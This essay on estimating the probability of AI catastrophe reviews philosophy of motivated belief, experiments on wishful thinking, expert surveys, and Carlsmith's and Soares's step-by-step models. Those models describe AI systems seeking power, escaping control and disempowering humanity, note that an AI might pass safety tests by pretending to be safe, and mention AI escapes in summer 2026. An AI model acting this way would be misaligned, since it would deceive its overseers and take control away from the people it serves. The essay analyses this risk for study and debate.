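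In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but she defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She bases her case on the format in which advisers must report their results and on the difference between private and public decisions. Suppose an adviser privately thinks a risk is between 2% and 10%, but the official form offers only "low", "medium" and "high". None of these options matches what the adviser believes, so choosing one means deciding which mistake would do more harm.

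These replies show that Jeffrey's division of labour is never complete, but they don't justify shifting an estimate towards what someone hopes or fears. A researcher who had to make a judgement call can publish the result under each option. Hiding caution in the estimate is worse, because the next person can't correct for it. If an analyst doubles an estimate of 2% to be safe, and a department head and a minister each double it again, the government acts on 16%, which none of them had evidence for. If all three halved it to avoid a panic, the figure would be 0.25%.

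### Believing that one will keep a promise

In his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić defends believing against the evidence in a narrower class of cases, where success is up to the believer. His earlier paper, *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), sets out the problem with the example of a smoker who decides to quit. She knows that most attempts fail and has no reason to think she is an exception, so she would be going against the evidence if she believed that she will never smoke again. But if she believes that she will probably relapse, she can't sincerely tell her family that she has given up, and it is doubtful whether she has seriously decided to.

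Marušić argues that degrees of belief don't solve this. Someone who is 66% sure that a friend's train will be on time can't sincerely assert that it will be, and someone 66% sure of staying married can't sincerely promise to. Promising only to try to quit smoking doesn't help either. If the promise means refusing every cigarette, it is as hard to keep as a promise to quit, and if it allows a cigarette whenever the craving is strong, it is hardly a promise.

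Marušić's solution is that people can settle what they will do either by predicting it from evidence or by deciding it for practical reasons. When an action is up to them, they should decide, and they may then believe that they will do it. They should treat the statistics as a sign of how hard it will be. In an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall, he gives the example of a marathon with a lottery for starting places. A runner has an 80% chance of a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would multiply the two and get 64%. The runner can't decide to win the lottery, but she can decide to run if she gets a place. If she treats that decision as settled, she can put her chance of running at 80%.

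On Marušić's definition, something is up to a person only if they could fail at it in just one way, by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking meets this condition, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because an applicant can do their best and still lose to stronger candidates. The condition also limits James's argument, which he wanted to use to defend religious faith. Marušić says nobody may believe in God for practical reasons, because whether God exists isn't up to anyone.

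Surviving advanced AI isn't up to any one person in this sense. A safety researcher could work for twenty years and still die because of a mistake at a company on another continent. It isn't up to a single company either, since its engineers could do everything possible and still misjudge what their system had learned. A company can decide to keep a pledge, such as never releasing a model that fails a certain test, and on Marušić's view its directors may believe they will keep it. They still have to predict whether keeping it will be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

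The smoker can make a decision and carry it out herself, but humanity has no common will that decides for everyone. This is a problem for the possible reply that avoiding unfriendly AI is up to humanity as a whole, because nobody will face one unless people build it. Each of us is an outsider to the choices of eight billion others, and Marušić accepts that an outsider, such as the smoker's doctor, should base expectations on the statistics. He makes an exception for people who receive a promise and trust the person who made it, and a government might want to trust an AI company's pledge in this way. But he adds that trust must take trustworthiness into account, and it is hard to see how officials could judge that without the evidence of the company's record.

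Believing in one's own success can also be risky. Marušić's smoker, sure she will quit, moves her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section, and she loses very little if she relapses. A gambler who is equally sure he will quit may see no need to have the casino ban him, and he could lose his house if he relapses. Knowing that it will be hard to stop gives him some reason to ask for the ban, but the chance that he will fail gives him a much better one. Similarly, engineers who were sure of making a safe AI would have little reason to build an off switch.

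### Hope, resolve and working assumptions

Much of what James and Marušić want to protect doesn't require anyone to raise a credence. A person can hope for survival whether they put its probability at 1% or 99%, because hope only requires wanting something and thinking it possible. Resolve, a firm decision to keep doing something, can be strong even when success is unlikely.

Jeffrey finds resolve of this kind in Plato's *Meno*. Meno doubts that anybody can inquire into what they don't already know. Socrates admits that he isn't confident of everything in his reply, but says he will fight for the view that people ought to inquire. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge is worth about a thousand times the effort of looking for it, looking is rational even when the probability of finding it is 0.001. In cases like this, he says, faith means "commitment to a line of action". Tsimerman's move from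 mathematics to AI safety is such a commitment, because his case for it holds even if the move reduces the risk only slightly.

People also need to keep their resolve when others disagree. Buchak, in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement*, argues that disagreement between equally qualified people shifts the balance of evidence, but that on certain kinds of claims a person should keep their belief anyway. Safety researchers who reconsidered their careers after every good criticism would get little done, but they can continue the work while lowering their estimate of the danger. If they refuse to lower it, a sceptic may refuse to raise theirs on the same principle, and neither will learn from the other.

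Other philosophers give practical considerations a wider role. McCormick, in *Believing Against the Evidence*, holds that the ultimate standards for judging beliefs are the same as those for judging actions, and Pasnau (2018) argues that a world as far from ideal as ours needs norms of belief besides evidence. Their views might seem to excuse someone who has no influence over AI and sleeps better believing that the risk is 0.01%. Clifford would answer that no belief is a private matter, because people pass on their beliefs and their habits of believing. His answer is too severe if it means that one person's comforting belief does great harm, but millions of people with such beliefs could affect elections. A person can also sleep better by thinking about the risk less often, without changing their estimate of it.

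Acting on an assumption is different from both hope and resolve. A researcher who puts the chance that the alignment problem is solvable at 20% may still plan her work as if it were solvable, because the work will be useful only if it is. Even Clifford allows something like this. He says people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because the results of acting can supply the missing evidence. But an assumption that suits one decision may be wrong for another. If a government asks the same researcher whether to halt AI development, she has to go back to her 20% estimate, because a halt would matter most in the 80% of cases she had set aside.

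## Whether wanting or fearing an outcome changes its judged probability

Psychologists have tested whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it, but the effect of the wish is hard to separate from other influences. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain these figures, but some voters may have come to support the candidate they already thought would win, and what others knew about a candidate may have shaped both their preference and their forecast. To show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it, an experimenter has to assign which outcome each participant wants.

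Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed experiments on whether wanting an outcome changes its judged probability and found only 17 reports. They left out outcomes that people could influence, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so has good reason to think winning is more likely.

### Calling a card and giving its odds

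Most of these experiments follow one that a psychologist named Marks ran with children in 1951. She told them what share of a pack were picture cards and whether drawing a picture would win or lose them a point, then asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected a picture if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Undergraduates in a 1953 version showed a smaller difference: across all the packs, they expected the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

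Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of this kind, with 841 people in total. The odds of people predicting a wanted outcome were 2.26 times the odds of their predicting an unwanted one. If people predict an unwanted card half the time, for example, they predict a wanted card about 69% of the time. Asking or paying people to be accurate made little difference.

The effect almost disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead of a prediction. Across nine samples with 286 people, wanting the outcome raised the answer by an average of 0.01 standard deviations.

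Krizan and Windschitl offer three overlapping explanations. First, someone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for the probability, but when asked for a prediction, "marked" and "unmarked" are equally good guesses, so people may choose based on the prize. Second, people may treat a request for a number as a test of arithmetic and answer more carefully. Third, someone who would hate to miss a win may predict one at lower odds without thinking it more likely. In line with this, the effect was largest when half the cards were marked, though the differences between packs could be due to chance.

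Card games show the effect clearly because the experimenter knows the true odds, can randomly assign which outcome participants want, and asks a question that the evidence often doesn't settle. But the strongest result in this literature concerns predictions of which outcome will occur, while P(doom) is a probability.

Few experiments have used events that are less like a lottery. In two studies, the psychologist Price split people into arbitrary teams for a dart contest, and they rated their own team's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents rated it. Other researchers promised some people a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones share index moved by at least 20 points in a week, and others a ticket if it didn't, but the promise had no effect on the probabilities they gave. In another experiment, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won a guessing contest.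 They became optimistic only if they had already seen that contestant win the first round, so wanting an outcome may raise its judged probability only when there is some evidence for it.

In their own experiment, Krizan and Windschitl asked people to forecast a teammate's results in a trivia contest. People were too hopeful about easy categories such as fast food chains and too gloomy about hard ones such as baroque music, with no optimism overall. This was probably because they thought about how their teammate would do and forgot that the opponent faced the same questions. Across the five experiments with usable figures (409 participants), the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who wants an outcome has about a 56% chance of giving it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't.

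### Shocks, losses and unclear evidence

A prize of a few dollars does little to reproduce dread. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used the threat of electric shocks instead. At the University of Amsterdam, 60 participants saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew that one of the two tilts would be followed by a mild shock one time in three, whatever they answered. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to favour either answer. They correctly identified 72.3% of the patterns with the safe tilt but only 68.6% of those with the tilt linked to shocks.

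Four online experiments replaced the shock with money.

| What people judged | What was at stake | People | Accuracy gap in favour of the welcome pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 60 | about 4 points |
| Tilt of one pattern | Losing money | 221 | about 17 points |
| Overall tilt of eight patterns | Losing money | 426 | about 4 points |
| Whether more dots were red or blue | Losing money | 407 | about 8 points |
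| Tilt of one pattern | Losing money | 300 | about 14 points |
| Tilt of one pattern | Winning money | 300 | about −5 points |

These gaps are twice as large as the bias itself, because reluctance to report the threatening pattern lowers accuracy when it appears and also raises accuracy when it doesn't. Over the first four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. If the two appeared equally often, people reported the threat about 46% of the time instead of 50%. In the shock experiment, participants also stated their confidence, and on average they gave a 48.6% probability of having seen the dangerous pattern, when the true share was 50%. This shift in stated probabilities, which did not occur with cards, was only about 1.4 percentage points.

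Unclear evidence made the bias worse. With the shock, the gap was about 8 points for the patterns hardest to read and about 2.5 points for the others. The gap also grew with difficulty in the next three experiments.

Pay for accuracy did less than Engelmann and colleagues had expected. They started from a model in which people choose a comforting belief and pay for it in lost prizes and mental strain. It predicts an accuracy gap of

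*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ).

Here *Z* is how unpleasant the shock is, *q* is its probability after a dangerous pattern, σ is how much anxiety matters to the person, *M* is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the strain of believing something against the evidence. This strain grows as the evidence gets clearer. The gap should shrink with a larger prize and widen with a larger threat.

Neither prediction held up well. In the first three experiments, raising the prize from €1 to €20 (5p to £10 in one experiment) made no significant difference, although people took longer and said they concentrated harder. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

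The dot task differed because people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. In this task, a larger prize raised accuracy by about 1.6 points and narrowed the gap among people who said they sometimes counted. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people may be able to deceive themselves almost freely, up to a limit set by the quality of their evidence. On that account, money helps only if it leads people to get better evidence.

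The last experiment may explain why earlier ones found so little effect. Half of its 600 participants could lose 50p at a time from a starting sum, and the others could win 50p at a time, with the same possible totals. Only those who could lose money showed wishful thinking. Those who could win it were slightly pessimistic, perhaps because anyone who correctly reported "no gain" could collect the accuracy bonus as a consolation. Fear of a loss made people see less danger, the opposite of what sceptics of AI risk usually assume.

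Most people's judgments leaned away from the threat, but some leaned towards it. Each person's tendency was fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two halves of their trials.

### Football fans who kept hoping

Wishful thinking might fade if people repeatedly saw how their predictions turned out. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) tested this on fans of American football, who care more about results than students care about cards. Every week of the 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and the winning margin of each game. They earned up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, the best forecaster won a $50 gift card, and a website showed everybody's earnings. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys.

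The fans predicted that their favourite teams would win about 69% of the time, but the teams won exactly half of their games. The fans were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. They did get better at telling which games their own team would win, though the margins they predicted showed no such improvement. Similarly, a weather forecaster whose predictions are ten degrees too warm on average can get better at telling hot days from cold ones without losing the bias.

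Researchers can't assign people a favourite team at random, so Massey and colleagues had to rule out other explanations statistically. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite, and still 16 points more likely after allowing for the bookmakers' forecast, the actual result, the team's quality and how well the fan knew the team. Fans were also more optimistic about teams they merely liked, and in weeks when they wanted a win more.

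As with cards, the bias was largest when the outcome was most uncertain. Massey and colleagues say that a 50% chance of victory looks like 70% to a fan, but they didn't measure this, because the fans named winners and did not give probabilities. The data would look the same if every fan thought the game was even and 70% of them chose their own team anyway. The predicted margins were also biased, which is harder to explain as tie-breaking. Massey and colleagues acknowledge that loyalty could still have led fans to predict better results than they expected. A later study offered up to $50 for accuracy, but according to Engelmann and colleagues, this didn't correct the fans' optimism.

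### Dangers that seem more likely

Other experiments found the opposite effect. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, gave everyone the same evidence and varied only the severity of the outcome. *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris's doctoral thesis (2009), describes the task in detail. People saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree, with one colour for good fruit and another for bad. Some read that the bad apples were sour, and others read that they were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. Everyone then estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

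In three studies, with 73, 100 and 227 usable participants, people who had read about poison gave higher estimates than people who had read about sour fruit, although both groups saw the same grids. The reported statistics imply gaps of roughly 5, 3 and 3 percentage points.

The effect disappeared in a story about a bomber pilot who has to drop a bomb near a river. People judged the bomb no more likely to miss the water if it would hit a crowded city than if it would hit empty fields. Further studies suggested that control was the reason, because people gave severe outcomes higher probabilities when there was some sign that human action could still affect them. Four studies of good outcomes found no effect.

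Harris and colleagues explain this by the unequal harm the two kinds of error can do. If the farmer underestimates the danger, his daughter may die. If he overestimates it, he may build a fence he didn't need. Someone unsure of the exact figure therefore has reason to report a high one. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation does harm *a* and each point of overestimation does harm *b*. Expected harm is lowest when the probability that the report is at least as high as the true figure is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A person who glances at the grid may think the share of bad trees is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If both errors are equally harmful, they should report 50%. If underestimating is three times as harmful, they should report 55%, even though they believe the same thing about the trees. When nobody can act on the estimate, neither error does any harm, so there is no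 reason to add a margin.

On this account, people's beliefs are unbiased, but they report their best guess plus a safety margin that grows with their uncertainty. If underestimating is again three times as bad as overestimating, someone who thought the risk of extinction was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25% to 12% would report about 9%, although their best guess is about 6%.

Estimates of the bad outcome rose in the poisoned-apple task and fell in the electric-shock task. One possible reason is that the farmer could still save his daughter, while the people in Amsterdam couldn't prevent the shock and could only make themselves feel better. If so, people who think they can influence AI may overstate the risk, and people who feel helpless may understate it. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

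Fear can also affect decisions without changing anyone's probability estimate. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people who feel a strong emotion neglect probability and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. A frightened person who demands a ban on advanced AI may therefore have the same P(doom) as a calm person who opposes one.

### The dispute over good and bad news

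In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people learn more from good news than from bad. They asked people to estimate their own chance of suffering a misfortune such as cancer, told them how common it is, and then asked again. People who learned that the misfortune was more common than they had estimated changed their answers less than people who learned that it was rarer. If people generally do this, someone who reads equal amounts of reassuring and alarming research about AI will end up too hopeful.

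Shah, Harris and colleagues replied in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016) that people with no bias could produce the same pattern. One reason is that the task can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a woman thinks that 20% of people get a certain disease, but puts her own risk at 10% because she is fit. She then learns that the true rate is 15%. The experimenter counts this as bad news because 15% is above her estimate of her own risk, but it is good news because the disease is rarer than she thought. If her fitness multiplies the odds by the same factor as before, she should lower her own estimate to about 7%. The experimenter would then wrongly record that she had ignored bad news.

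The artefact arises whether the event is good or bad. If the same figures described the chance of winning a prize, the woman would seem to be ignoring good news. Shah and colleagues therefore predicted that people would look pessimistic about rare, pleasant events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* reports that they found this, and suggests that the two sides run an experiment together.

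Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics' own methods were flawed. They found the bias for pleasant events as well as unpleasant ones, and reported that people came closer to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, when the news was good. They also asked people how common they thought each event was, and sorted the news by that estimate as well as by the person's own risk (Garrett, 2017). The bias appeared with either method of sorting, which answers the example of the fit woman but not every statistical objection. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports another pattern, widespread conservatism, meaning that people revise their beliefs less than the evidence warrants. A researcher who formed a low estimate of AI risk ten years ago and has barely changed it since may be showing conservatism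 rather than hope.

The two sides disagree about how people respond to a known rate. No such rate exists for extinction caused by AI, so nobody could run the task on P(doom).

### What AI experts want and what they expect

The most direct evidence on experts is a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). About two thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science and mathematics. The answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field also asked how far the experts agreed with nine statements about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5.

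The experts' beliefs correlated with their preferences. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", with an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. People who preferred faster development were also more likely to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks.

This survey has the same weakness as the 1932 election figures, and a further one. A voter's forecast gives them little reason to prefer a candidate, but someone who believes that people can always switch AI off has a good reason to want it sooner. Unbiased experts would therefore show the same correlation, so we can't tell from the survey how much of it comes from wishful thinking.

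Field puts more weight on knowledge. "Scalable oversight" covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the experts who knew the term agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read it.

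The survey included an experiment in which Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts, including a vivid scenario of the near future and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also didn't directly test the effect of preferences, because it varied only what people read.

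The survey of the Harvard audience has the same limitation, so neither study isolates the effect of preference on judgments of AI risk. That would be hard to do because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and experimenters can't randomly assign people to want the opposite. Experimenters could instead vary smaller stakes, for example by giving half of a group of volunteers shares in an AI company, showing everyone the same ambiguous safety report and asking how dangerous the system is.

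### From a flashed pattern to extinction

Experimenters can measure these biases because they know how many cards were marked or how often a team won, but they have no comparable figure for extinction. Engelmann and colleagues also warn that the size of the effects they found varies with the setting and is unlikely to predict what happens elsewhere.

The finding about unclear evidence is the most likely to apply to estimates of extinction. Wishes had the most influence on judgments of hard patterns and evenly matched games, and the evidence about extinction is less clear than either. Krizan and Windschitl also suspect that people let their wishes influence them less when they expect someone to check the answer, but people who give a very low estimate of extinction have no such check to expect.

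Reporting a threat 46% of the time instead of 50% cuts the odds by roughly 15%, which would turn Hubinger's 10% into about 8.6%. A shift as large as the football fans', from 50% to 70%, would turn it into about 4.5% if hope lowered the estimate by that much. Getting from 10% to one in a million would require cutting the odds by a factor of more than 100,000. People who weigh evidence in a motivated way may do it repeatedly, but a 15% cut at each of ten steps would bring 10% down to only about 2%, and reaching one in a million would take around seventy steps. Wishful thinking of the kind seen in experiments could therefore explain why one person says 5% and another 10%, but it poorly explains an estimate of one in a million unless dread of extinction distorts judgment far more than dread of a small shock or a lost £5.

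The direction of the bias is even less certain. Fear lowered estimates in the Amsterdam study, but a deadly outcome raised them in the orchard study, and some individuals went against their group's trend. So we can't tell from an AI researcher's terror of extinction whether their estimate is too high or too low.

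## Building the estimate from its parts

People who estimate the risk from unfriendly AI often combine several judgments, whereas the volunteers in Amsterdam made one at a time. In 2010, a contributor to LessWrong asked Yudkowsky's institute for a formula with variables, so that readers could enter their own values and get a probability. One sceptic replied that running a made-up number through a formula doesn't make it any better. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected the result to be too uncertain to justify either alarm or complacency.

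For decades, engineers have estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. They warn that it works best when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI, and that experts still disagree about how to model AI risk.

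The rule for combining steps is not in dispute. If a disaster requires A, B and C, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

This always holds, so when the method gives a bad answer, either some of the numbers are wrong or the disaster doesn't require every step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely AI systems were to escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

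| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
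| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third premise hard to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to make an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but perhaps not so difficult to make one that behaved well in the circumstances it would meet. An AI might pass its tests by pretending to be safe, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking out for. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less severe than humans losing control.

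He rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his result was unstable. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about AI, and that he found it difficult to allow for this.

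### A little off every step

Multiplying the probabilities of six steps gives 53% if each is 90%, 26% if each is 80%, and 5% if each is 60%. Someone who would otherwise say 90% for each step, but says 80% because they hope for good news, therefore cuts the final estimate by about half, even though none of their individual answers looks unreasonable.

The bias in the Amsterdam experiments was smaller than that, cutting the odds of a threat by roughly 15%. If hope cut the odds in Carlsmith's final estimate by the same amount, the estimate would fall from 5.1% to 4.4%. If it cut the odds of each of his six premises by that amount, premises at 65% would fall to 61% and those at 40% would fall to 36%. The final estimate would then fall further, to 3.6%, because the bias would apply six times instead of once.

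Fear can distort the estimate in the same way. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, doubles Carlsmith's total to just over 10%. Raising only the fifth premise, from 40% to 80%, has the same effect. Both changes produce a figure like his revised one, but a critic could ask for the evidence behind a jump to 80% and would hardly notice a rise from 40% to 46%.

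Publishing the steps behind an estimate lets readers look for places where preference has distorted it. If someone gives only a final figure, such as 5%, preference may have distorted it just as much, but readers can't check where.

### Steps that share a cause

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which put his chance of the nomination at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump went on to win the nomination.

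Yudkowsky used this example to name the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's entry defines the fallacy as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main objection, that people judge the later stages as if they had learned nothing from the earlier ones. If Trump had survived four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought in 2015, and so had a better chance in the fifth.

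Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control, and that disaster requires six steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 30% chance if it is easy. Before any step has happened, each has a 60% chance. But each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely.

| Step | Judged alone | Judged after the earlier steps |
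|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 60% | 75% |
| Third | 60% | 84% |
| Fourth | 60% | 88% |
| Fifth | 60% | 89% |
| Sixth | 60% | 90% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **27%** |

Someone who judges each step in isolation gets a final probability less than a fifth of the correct one. Yudkowsky concluded, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that people should not break estimates into steps at all. His other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that a body frozen after death would be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had all been conditional on the earlier stages, though he hadn't made this clear. If they were, he had used the rule correctly. Carlsmith adds that avoiding steps has a drawback too, because someone who guesses the conclusion's probability directly may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

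### Soares against Carlsmith

Carlsmith's probabilities were also conditional, but Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he did not raise the later ones enough. Soares says that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to stay near 50% on each step, and that *n* steps at 50% always give 1 in 2*ⁿ*, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the method.

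Carlsmith tried to guard against this by adding a three-step version, which also came to about 5%. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent support. Soares put his own numbers into the three-step version.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it dangerous but attractive | 35% | 95% |
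| It disempowers humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| **Total** | **5%** | **77%** |

When Soares went through all six steps, he got 69%. He took the lower figure as a sign that he had made the same mistake, and said his true estimate was above 77%. But the extra steps lowered his total by only eight points, and they can't explain most of the gap between him and Carlsmith, since the two were still 72 points apart when both used three steps.

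The table shows that they disagree most about the third step, where Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's. Carlsmith expected smaller disasters to warn people in time. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the warning would probably never come. If it did, he expects people to waste it, as he thinks they wasted the warning of Covid-19 by failing to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He could imagine worldwide bans if a rogue AI killed 50 million people.

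The escapes of summer 2026 are some evidence for Carlsmith's view that warnings can come early and that people notice them. The escapes did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, but they drew the attention of AI companies and governments. It is too soon to say whether the response will be enough.

Progress in AI since 2021 has also made Carlsmith's first premise more likely. Raising it from 65% to 100% and leaving the others alone would give an estimate of 7.9%. But the others should change too, because AI that arrives early leaves less time to learn how to control it. Soares said he would be much more hopeful if it arrived after 2070.

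### Other routes to the same end

A chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to the disaster, so it is a lower limit on the disaster's total probability. Carlsmith's example of another route is AI systems that scientists build out of curiosity, though nobody has strong incentives to build them. Soares mentions systems that people release by accident. Carlsmith answers that nearly every story of disaster includes most of his premises, and he doubts that the exceptions make up close to half of the risk.

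Adding routes can inflate a total just as adding steps can shrink it. Suppose someone lists ten separate ways that AI might end human control and gives each a 5% chance, because anything lower feels overconfident. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If an unbiased estimate for each of the ten routes were 1%, the total would be just under 10%, assuming the routes are independent. Raising each estimate to 5% out of fear roughly quadruples the total, to about 40%. But many such routes depend on the same thing, such as an AI that can outwit its makers, which makes the total lower than it would be if they were independent. In the extreme case, where all ten happen together or not at all, ten routes at 5% have a total probability of only 5%. When every step in a chain must happen, a shared cause has the opposite effect, making the chain more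 likely than the product of the steps' separate probabilities.

Engineers' fault trees can handle both cases because they mark whether a failure needs all of several causes or any one of them. Jackson and colleagues also describe Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which events make others more likely. In the six-step example, such a network would include "AI is hard to control" as a separate item that affects every step. Someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

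### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, to check whether the wording affected his answers, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Soares objects that both versions have the same structure, in which disaster happens only if every step goes wrong. He thinks a fair test would also include a chain in which safety requires every step to go right.

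In Soares's example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares says are not his own figures. The chance of survival is then 22.5%, so the same caution that produced a low risk in Carlsmith's chain produces a risk of 77.5% here. With six steps at 50% each, the risk is 1.6% if disaster requires all six and 98.4% if safety requires all six.

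Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, for instance. If *c* is the probability that all the steps in a chain happen, and *r* is the probability of reaching the same outcome when they don't, the full probability is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

In Soares's example, *c* is 22.5%. If people had a 50% chance of surviving even when some of the three conditions failed, their total chance of survival would be 61%. The same formula applies to Carlsmith's chain to disaster, where the percentage point or two he adds implies an *r* of about 1% or 2%. Each man's conclusion therefore depends heavily on *r*, which isn't part of his chain.

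Carlsmith thinks some predictions really do require many things to happen. If someone says you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of each step. It is harder to identify the steps an argument really needs without adding others to lower the estimate. For AI, those steps depend on which outcome is the default. Soares thinks a good future is a very specific outcome, so he treats safety as the result that requires many things to happen. Someone who expects developers to notice and fix most problems will say this about disaster instead. Neither can use the resulting estimate as independent evidence for the view that led them to choose those steps.

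### Ranges in place of single numbers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) keeps Carlsmith's structure but replaces each single number with the spread of people's estimates. Alex Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe in which it escapes control. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step separately and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times.

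About half of these simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates gave a headline figure of 1.6% and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

When people multiply probabilities, low answers change the product more than high ones. If a typical answer is 60%, replacing it with 10% divides the product by six, while replacing it with 100% multiplies the product by only 1.67. One low answer is therefore enough to make a simulated world fairly safe, even if the other answers are high.

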